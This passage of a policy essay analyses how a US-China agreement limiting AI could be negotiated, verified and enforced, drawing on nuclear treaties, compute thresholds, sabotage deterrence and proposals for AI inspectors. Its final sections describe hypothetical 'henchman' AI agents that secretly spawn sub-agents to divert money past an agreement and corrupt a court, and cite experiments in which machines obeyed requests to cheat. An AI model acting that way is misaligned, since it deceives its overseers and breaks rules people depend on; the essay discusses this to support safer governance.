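Another objection is that nobody would win, because the apparent winner would lose control of its own AI. Scher and colleagues therefore call the incentive to defect illusory. This belief could make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose a government values successful cheating at 20 and a catastrophe at −100. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which the draft treaty describes as a common estimate among experts, its expected payoff from cheating falls to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Cooperation can then survive up to about a 21% chance of a final outcome each year, rather than 0.6%.

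What counts is what governments believe. A leader who wrongly expects a decisive victory will be just as tempted as one who is right.

### Why long agreements are harder to reach

A long future may make promises easier to keep, but Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that it can also make lasting agreements harder to reach. Two states usually want different terms, and the longer the terms will last, the more each side can gain by holding out for better ones.

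Fearon modelled the negotiations as a contest of patience. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, and the only two possible deals split it 70–30 in favour of one side or the other. Each side loses 0.5 for every year without a deal. If they don't settle immediately, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of 2.5 years when both sides discount the future by 10% a year, and 12.5 years when they discount it by 2%.

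Lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side that gains less has less to lose by cheating. A permanent cap on AI capabilities that kept China behind would have this weakness. If the parties expect that no deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously, though they may still talk. When negotiations are slow, outsiders can't easily tell whether the two sides disagree about terms or doubt that any deal would hold.

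Some evidence supports Fearon's argument. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of international agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments may leave out an end date when attempting something more ambitious, which could explain some of the difference.

### End dates, escape clauses and exits

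Most international agreements have an end date. In the random sample in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental agreements had one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use end dates more when they are uncertain about the future and averse to risk.

An end date can make a promise more believable. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. All of them could accept fixed quotas for a few years because they knew they would renegotiate. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The cooperation lasted for decades through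 a series of short agreements. Conversely, a government may readily sign a permanent treaty because the text is too vague to require much.

Like the coffee producers, Washington and Beijing don't know which of them will be ahead in five years. But a coffee exporter couldn't gain permanent control of the coffee trade by exceeding its quota for one season.

Koremenos's book also covers escape clauses, which let a party suspend a duty in an emergency without leaving the agreement. Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that used such a clause had to compensate its partners or accept equivalent retaliation, so it had a reason not to invent emergencies. A government might want a similar clause in an AI agreement to train a defensive model after an attack. But compensating the other parties would be difficult, because the government's researchers would keep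 what they learned during the emergency.

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains that making a treaty easy to leave encourages states to join and to promise more, but also lets them leave whenever a promise becomes inconvenient. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join, or stay in and cheat. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

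Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004 for treaties with more than two parties. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded in that period, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member to withdrawal. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

These figures are less reassuring for AI than they look. Many of the treaties dealt with routine matters, and the count leaves out secret breaches and threats to withdraw. It also excludes two-state treaties, which states leave much more often and which end when either side withdraws. An American–Chinese agreement on AI would probably start as a two-state treaty.

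### Four nuclear agreements

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium programme but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had served all but one day of the notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Sanctions followed but didn't stop the programme, as Scher and colleagues note, and harsher punishment was dangerous now that North Korea had a nuclear weapon.

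The Iran nuclear deal collapsed even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its breakout time, meaning how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. President Donald Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles, and he withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. He needed nobody's consent to leave because President Barack Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by early 2023 a senior American official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

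The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no end date. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Russia's alleged cheating was the official reason, but the treaty had also become less attractive to the United States as China grew stronger. American officials complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

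New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments had used the only extension it permitted in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting them after the treaty expired, to allow time for a new agreement. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

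AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" treaty that included China. China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. Six months later they were not talking, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The headline means "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", which is a fair summary of Fearon's bargaining problem.

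On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). If their governments, with decades of nuclear experience, can't replace an expiring limit on weapons they can count, they may find it harder to replace a limit on AI.

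### Why limits on computing wear out

A limit on the computing power used to train a model becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². If that decline continued, a capability that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, so developers could reach it without being monitored.

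The draft would also let people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could reach the same capability in 27 days after three years.

Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the required computing about sevenfold. The 2024 estimate may also be too low now, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, monitoring would miss the run after two years.

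For these reasons the draft also bans research that would improve general AI models. It concedes that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that limits on computing won't last without one. It estimates that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. A small group using ordinary computers to work on a completely different approach to AI would be much harder to find.

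### Breakout in months

Breakout is a rush to a forbidden capability after leaving or secretly breaking an agreement. AI breakout could be quick because the chips that answer users' questions can also train models. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's limit, in about four months. It would also have to bring its researchers back and prepare the training, though it could do some of that in secret beforehand. Scher and colleagues say that if governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so people could keep using today's AI.

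The danger also depends on the rival's capacity. If both countries have similar chips and skills, the defector's head start lasts only as long as the other takes to notice and react. A rival with 20,000 chips would need about 19 months for the same run, so noticing the defection immediately would not protect it. A treaty that froze each country's stock of chips could leave the weaker country permanently exposed.

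### Changes of government

Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen applied only while both men were in charge, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A possible change of government affects the earlier calculation in the same way as a possible end to the race. If a new government takes office every four years and has a 30% chance of abandoning the agreement, that is equivalent to a chance of about 9% each year. An agreement can survive that risk if the temptation is 10, but not if it is 20.

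Senate approval makes an agreement harder to conclude, but a later president can still leave it, as happened with the INF Treaty. Voluntary promises by AI companies have even less protection, since a new chief executive may be able to drop them without notice. A government that fears its rival's next leader will abandon an agreement may want a commitment that no leader can undo, which is one attraction of having AI systems enforce it.

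### Ways to make an agreement last

Automatic revision is the most direct remedy for limits that become outdated. A treaty could cut its training threshold to a third every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would test models trained within the limits and adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by an executive council led by the United States and China. Their proposal calls for a full review only every three years, and a threefold annual improvement would compound to 27-fold in that time.

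A threshold that falls automatically is harder to delay than one that stays put until everyone agrees to lower it, because a party that benefits from delay has to persuade the others to stop the reduction rather than simply object. But a fixed schedule can still be wrong. If the threshold falls threefold a year while the real improvement is tenfold, it will be about 11 times too high after two years. And as the threshold fell, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

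Short renewable terms suit a technology that is hard to forecast, and they may get an agreement signed sooner. But a party that expects no renewal has no future cooperation to protect, so it may cheat before the term ends, and a rival that foresees this may cheat even earlier. With annual terms, a temptation of 10 and a weight of 0.9, each side must believe that renewal is at least 86% likely to keep complying. Negotiators could help by making renewal automatic unless a party objects. New START could not be extended again, so it expired when relations were too poor for the parties to replace it.

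A notice period should be longer than the breakout time. In the four-month example, the three months required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be too short, while the 12 months in the MIRI draft would give the other side time to prepare. A notice period gives little protection if the departing state ignores it, as North Korea did. The draft therefore requires a departing state to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips during the notice period. Helfer's trade-off suggests that many governments would refuse to join on those terms.

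The draft mentions alternatives that rely less on the departing state's honesty, such as placing data centres in third countries or installing switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chips. Such switches would lengthen breakout time considerably, but they would also give each government a weapon to use against the other in an unrelated crisis, and a reason to look for ways to disable the switches on its own chips.

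The parties could also prepare for the agreement to fail by using the time it provides to make progress on safety. Amodei's plan aims for an extra year or two of alignment research. Researchers at MIRI think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but consider it too short to rely on. If researchers publish their methods and test them on the best models allowed, the benefits will outlast the agreement. But companies and governments will also have accumulated chips and ideas for making AI more capable, so the race might resume at a faster pace than before the agreement.

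Better safety methods can also weaken the agreement, because they make a renewed race less frightening, and fear of that race helps keep the parties in. In the original example, if the payoff from mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the minimum weight the parties must place on the future to keep cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The highest yearly chance of a final outcome that cooperation can survive falls from 44% to 26%. Stockpiling is still worthwhile if the agreement is likely to last only a few years anyway.

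## Punishing a state that breaks an agreement

Enforcement means penalizing a state that breaks an agreement, or withdrawing benefits from it, so that it doesn't gain by doing so. No court or police force can do this to the United States or China, so if one of them breaks an agreement, the other parties have to punish it themselves, and each would rather leave that to the others.

Suppose each of ten states loses 3 units from a breach, and any one of them could end it by imposing sanctions, but would lose 5 units by doing so. No state acts alone, because it would lose 5 to avoid losing 3. The ten together then lose 30, when they could have lost only 5. If they shared the loss from sanctions equally, each would lose only 0.5, but each would still prefer to leave it to the other nine. The United States met this problem when it restricted chip exports to China. It needed help from the Netherlands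 and Japan, whose companies make essential machines for chip factories. Both governments joined in 2023, after months of American pressure, although their own exporters stood to lose Chinese customers.

A treaty between two states has no bystanders, but the victim may prefer to forgive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a breach ended cooperation for ever. Yet afterwards both sides would get 3 a year by resuming cooperation, and only 1 by carrying out that threat. A cheat who expects forgiveness has little to fear. (Some people want AI systems to do the punishing partly for this reason.)

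One remedy is a punishment that benefits the victim. For one year the cheat cooperates and the victim doesn't, so the cheat gets 0 and the victim gets 5. Both then cooperate again and get 3 each. Over the two years, the cheat gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 each year, so it gains nothing by cheating if next year counts at least two-thirds as much as this year. In an AI agreement, a country caught training a forbidden model might have to stop all training while its rival caught up.

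### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. His plan was the first to propose punishing states for building nuclear weapons without letting a great power veto the punishment. Baruch said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

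The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project. Moscow wanted every country to destroy its bombs first. It also saw the veto as its main protection in the United Nations of 1946, where the United States had many more supporters and the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

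Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had drafted an earlier version without penalties, thought Baruch's additions made the plan less acceptable to the Soviet Union without making it stronger. With no veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped the other states from voting to punish it, but carrying out the punishment might have meant war. Stalin might still have rejected any plan that kept him from getting a bomb, even one without penalties.

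### Why exclusion worked for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They restricted imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Every UN member state eventually joined.

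The trade measures became stronger as membership grew, because outsiders lost a customer each time a country joined. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the measures, which kept out cheaper competitors. Poorer countries received money and extra time to change their factories. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it couldn't stop production on schedule, the other parties limited its exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its plants.

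AI has one of the conditions that made this possible, a concentrated supply chain. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced AI chips using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A third country would struggle to build frontier AI if the United States and China agreed to exclude it from this supply chain.

The other conditions are missing for AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a government that wants the most powerful AI has no harmless substitute. China is also building its own chip industry. A coalition that excluded either the United States or China would lack one of the two members it most needed.

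### Access only for those who comply

Under an access model, only parties that keep the agreement get chips, cloud computing and other benefits. One example is Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which a laggard gives up a dangerous technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

The penalty for breaking an agreement is the difference between what a state gets if it complies and what it gets if it cheats. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, whether or not China keeps any promise about AI, so leaving those restrictions in place wouldn't punish a breach. Under "chips for safety", Washington would relax its controls in return for limits it could verify. The best argument for this is that China would then have something to lose by cheating.

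The main argument against using chip sales as leverage is that nobody can take back chips already delivered. Suppose China had bought 500,000 chips and was receiving another 50,000 each quarter. If deliveries stopped after a breach, it would keep the 500,000 and could use them for a breakout. People who expect Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, as McGuire does, see such sales as rewarding China for a promise while giving it the means to break that promise. American leverage will also shrink as Chinese chips improve.

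Renting would avoid part of this problem. If the 500,000 chips were in a third country and controlled by an American company, the company could cut China off the same day. But China would be reluctant to depend on a service that Washington could stop during a dispute over Taiwan, and American policy has moved against such rentals, most recently with the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad.

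Washington has often changed its chip export rules for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 but told NVIDIA in July that it could resume sales of its H20 chip, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In January 2026 it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. An outside reviewer had to check the chips first, China could not use them for military purposes, and it could buy at most half as many as were sold to American customers, Newsday reported. By late February NVIDIA had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

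At the end of May the Commerce Department said that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences. Quartz (2026) quoted officials who said this had been the rule since 2023. But South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* suggested that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might already have been receiving the best American chips.

China can retaliate with its own export controls. In October 2025 it announced broad new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Within weeks it suspended them for a year as part of a truce, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In October 2026 AsiaOne reported that China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers restricted models that a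 company installs abroad, but not models that foreigners use through a website or app, and it exempts technology already released as open source.

In an access model, the supplier alone decides whether a breach has occurred. It can stop shipments within days, but a country with a large stock of chips may not feel much effect for months. The threat of a cutoff is credible against a nuclear power, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 without a military crisis. It may still be too weak to deter a government that expects to win the AI race with the chips it already has.

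### The MIRI draft

In a November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter arrangement that would forbid any party from building superintelligence or coming close to it.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New models | No training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Existing models | No further training above 10²³ operations |
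| Chips | Any group more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, moves to a declared building within 120 days |
| Records | Each party updates its list of these chips every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any |
| Research | A technical body bans or monitors work that would improve general AI models or make the agreement harder to verify |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. The research restrictions cover more efficient chips and ways to spread training across many small sites, because both would make violations easier to hide. Each government would have to punish researchers in its own country who broke the rules.

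Responses to a suspected breach would escalate in stages. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unconvincing, an executive council could order an inspection, and the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

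If the council acted immediately, inspectors could arrive about six days after a complaint. They could interrupt a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take a data centre with 100,000 H100s about 12 days. But the same data centre would need only 28 hours for a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, and would finish before they arrived. The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but too long to stop some of the breaches they are meant to stop.

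The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would let a majority of a 15-member council decide. Ten members would be elected, and the other five would be the permanent members of the UN Security Council, without their veto. This is close to what Baruch wanted, and the United States and China would probably dislike it.

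The November version avoids deadlock, but at greater risk, by letting any party with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project take Protective Actions by itself. The council reviews them afterwards. In a serious dispute, the United States or China would therefore be judging the other. Since the council needs consensus, the country that attacked could also block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

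Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for such action, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. The threat of force is credible against a small state, especially if the United States and China agree. It is much less credible between those two countries, because the promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep once missiles had hit a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

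### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI, argued that rivals can restrain each other even without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It has four steps:

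1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would not trust it to behave well, so they watch its AI projects closely.
3. If a project seems close to success, they sabotage it. They begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb data centres.
4. Every government expects this, so none tries to build superintelligence alone.

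Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an obvious red line, whereas AI improves gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) predicts that AI will also speed up AI research gradually, so no single advance would clearly justify an attack. It proposes drawing the line earlier, at something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

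Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement is a usable red line. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This answer is reasonable for a sudden, complete handover of research to AI, but it helps less with the situation Amodei described in September 2026, in which AI was already speeding up the creation of its successors while people were still involved.

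Even a clear line works only if states can see a rival cross it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Washington might then attack by mistake. Spies could also miss a better algorithm, since it needs no new buildings. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for much this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think a project run entirely by AIs would still need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice.

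They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a convincing threat to get the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, but it would then be threatening a wider war.

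The threat may also be too weak. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observed that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives the project up, so it has little to lose by trying. By the earlier formula for inspections, if success is worth 100 and sabotage leaves the state only 5 worse off than stopping would, sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it. MIRI doubts that sabotage could succeed that often. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, and a developer whose training run is sabotaged can restart from a saved copy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions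 by doing so.

Escalation is the most serious objection. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why nuclear powers rarely attack each other. Suppose an attack costs I and has a probability π of preventing retaliation, while retaliation would cost the attacker D. The attack pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 when π is 10%, but only more than about 12 when π is 90%. The paper argues that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate at all, so waiting for the winner to strike first would be a mistake.

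Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM depends on acting early rather than on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But a Chinese missile that destroyed an American data centre would leave the American nuclear arsenal intact. For China, π would be close to zero, so the prize would have to be enormous to justify the strike. Cyberattacks are much safer, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies learn to block them, only missiles will be left, and the situation will become dangerously unstable.

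China's fear of losing everything may also be exaggerated. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. If so, China could survive an American lead and would have less reason to start a war over it. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Some researchers would therefore rather reduce the fear than threaten sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience.

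Under MAIM, each government uses its own intelligence to decide whether a rival has gone too far. If so, a cyberattack prepared in advance could follow within hours. Covert sabotage is a credible threat against a nuclear power, but an open military attack mostly isn't. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the chance that such threats would work if the United States were ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. That is too low to rely on MAIM instead of an agreement, but high enough that an American government planning to race should take the threat seriously.

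### Punishment and openness

A government that expects punishment has a reason to hide whatever might provoke it. Arnold expects states under MAIM to adopt extreme secrecy and perhaps to spread false information that makes their AI look weaker than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other. Delaney suggests this could mean deliberately doing without the strongest cybersecurity. But weaker security that lets a rival watch or sabotage a project also lets thieves steal the model.

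Punishment could also discourage governments from reporting accidents. Suppose a company accidentally exceeds a training limit, its government has a 25% chance of being caught if it says nothing, and the penalty is 30. The expected penalty for silence is then 7.5. The government will keep quiet if an honest report brings the same penalty of 30, but reporting is the better choice if it brings a penalty of 5. Raising the penalty for concealed breaches to 100 would increase the expected penalty for silence to 25 and make honesty more attractive still, as long as the penalty for reported accidents stayed low.

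Under a similar rule in American aviation, a pilot who breaks a safety regulation by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI agreement could offer the same protection for accidents reported through the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. The protection would have to exclude deliberate breaches, or a state that cheated could escape punishment by confessing when inspectors came close to catching it.

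Leniency of this kind can't remove the fear of sabotage, because a rival would attack a project over what it might soon be able to do, even if nobody had broken a rule. Anthropic's proposed measure of how much AI research is done by AI would help other companies and governments judge when to slow down. But a foreign government that treated full automation as its red line could use the same figure to decide when to attack.

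## AI systems as enforcers: the proposal and its forms

Sanctions, exclusion and sabotage all depend on a government being willing to act after a breach, but governments may hesitate, misread the evidence or decide to forgive. Some researchers have therefore suggested giving part of the job to an AI enforcer, meaning an AI system that detects, judges, blocks or punishes breaches of an agreement. The proposals differ greatly in how much power the enforcer would have. An AI inspector would only report whether a state had broken a rule. Treaty-following agents would refuse to help their own government break a rule. An enforcer that both sides built together could stop or punish either side against its will.

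### Where the idea came from

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how controlling AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. The paper describes a scenario in which software as capable as skilled people designs its own successors so quickly that humans have no time to deliberate or supervise. Some writers had called for regulation to slow this process. Others, citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt. If events moved that fast, a council of diplomats would be too slow to enforce anything, which is one reason to consider an enforcer that works at the speed of software.

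Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI agreement would be harder to make work. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers everywhere. A state that cheated successfully might also become so powerful that later sanctions could not hurt it. They thought early AI systems might help with both problems. If those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone, with or without the consent of the losers of the race, and "go slow" from then on.

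In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Unification by treaty", Bostrom considered whether several powers that survive the arrival of advanced machine intelligence might then unite. Uniting could help them avoid wars and develop later AI systems more carefully. He observed that many useful treaties fail because inspection is expensive and inspectors may steal secrets, so better inspection technology should lead to more cooperation. But he was unsure whether AI would make inspection easier overall, because it would also help cheats hide. Digital minds could design a new weapon and leave hardly any physical trace. Even a perfect lie detector might fail against a leader who ordered subordinates to cheat and then had the memory of the order erased.

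*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the clearest early statement of the joint enforcer. It suggests that groups with serious disagreements could settle on a compromise, jointly design AI systems that embody it, and give those systems "appropriate military capabilities" to enforce it. Shulman and Armstrong's enforcer would serve whoever had won, whereas this one would uphold a bargain the parties had struck beforehand. It could solve the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it later.

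Finnveden and colleagues called this speculative and gave it only a few sentences. Most of their paper is about how long AI could keep an institution faithful to its original goals. They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. This conclusion is about feasibility, and they warned that making bad values permanent could be a catastrophe.

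### An inspector that reports only a verdict

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that inspections can expose so much that the loss of security outweighs the benefits of a deal. An AI inspector could limit this exposure by examining everything but disclosing almost none of what it sees.

Two governments might agree on the inspector's code and on the exact question it will answer, such as "Did any training run exceed the cap this week?" They would then install it on a sealed computer in each country's data centres. The inspector would read the training code, the chips' logs and the staff's messages, and then send a single word, "compliant" or "breach". If it couldn't read some of the data, it would report a breach, so that nobody gains by encrypting the evidence. Finally, the two governments would wipe the computers.

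A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a year of weekly verdicts would reveal no more than 52 bits, about as much as six letters of text. A frontier model's weights take up trillions of bits. But this protection depends on fixing the question in advance. With 20 yes-or-no questions of its own choosing, a government could pick out one possibility from a million, which might be enough to identify the technique behind a rival's best model.

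A simple program could add up chip-hours, so an AI inspector would be more useful where a rule calls for judgement. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, points out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show a violation. The same chips, however, can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to decide whether a capability is dangerous. People who can do this are expensive. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–$130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector could supply the expertise at many sites at once and wouldn't be hired away by a competitor.

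An article on verifying AI agreements in War on the Rocks, an American national security website, lists four questions: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a breach in time. An AI inspector mainly helps with the third question, and it can still observe only what the inspected state connects it to.

A bare verdict is also politically weak, because it gives the accused state no evidence to answer and the accuser none to show its allies. The treaty could let a small panel of human judges from both countries see the relevant files after a verdict of "breach". An honest state would then risk its secrets only if the inspector wrongly found it in breach.

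### Lawless agents

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe pointed out a different problem, which arises when AI agents do much of the work of companies and governments. Suppose companies X and Y agree to share the profits from AGI so that neither has to rush. Y's AI agent has the goal of making Y's shareholders as rich as possible. It could create a second agent that earns money secretly and sends it straight to the shareholders. The money would never appear in Y's accounts, so X could not claim its share. The agent might also corrupt the court that heard X's complaint. X can foresee that all this could happen without an order from anyone at Y, so it may refuse the deal even if it trusts Y's managers.

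O'Keefe proposes law-following AI, agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law. In the example, X and Y would promise to use only law-following agents and to tell those agents that the agreement was binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents. If a term was ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading.

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, applies the idea to states. It calls a loyal but lawless agent a "henchman" and argues that a government that employs henchmen is harder to trust. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, tell a journalist, or worry about sanctions and prosecution. An AI agent has little reason to do any of these. The paper cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and in which machines obeyed requests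 to cheat much more often than humans did. If AI agents had run the Soviet biological weapons programme, there might have been nobody to defect and expose it.

Henchmen also harm honest governments. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network on its own initiative to help the United States, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the break-in, and they might well assume that the US government had.

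### How treaty-following AI would work

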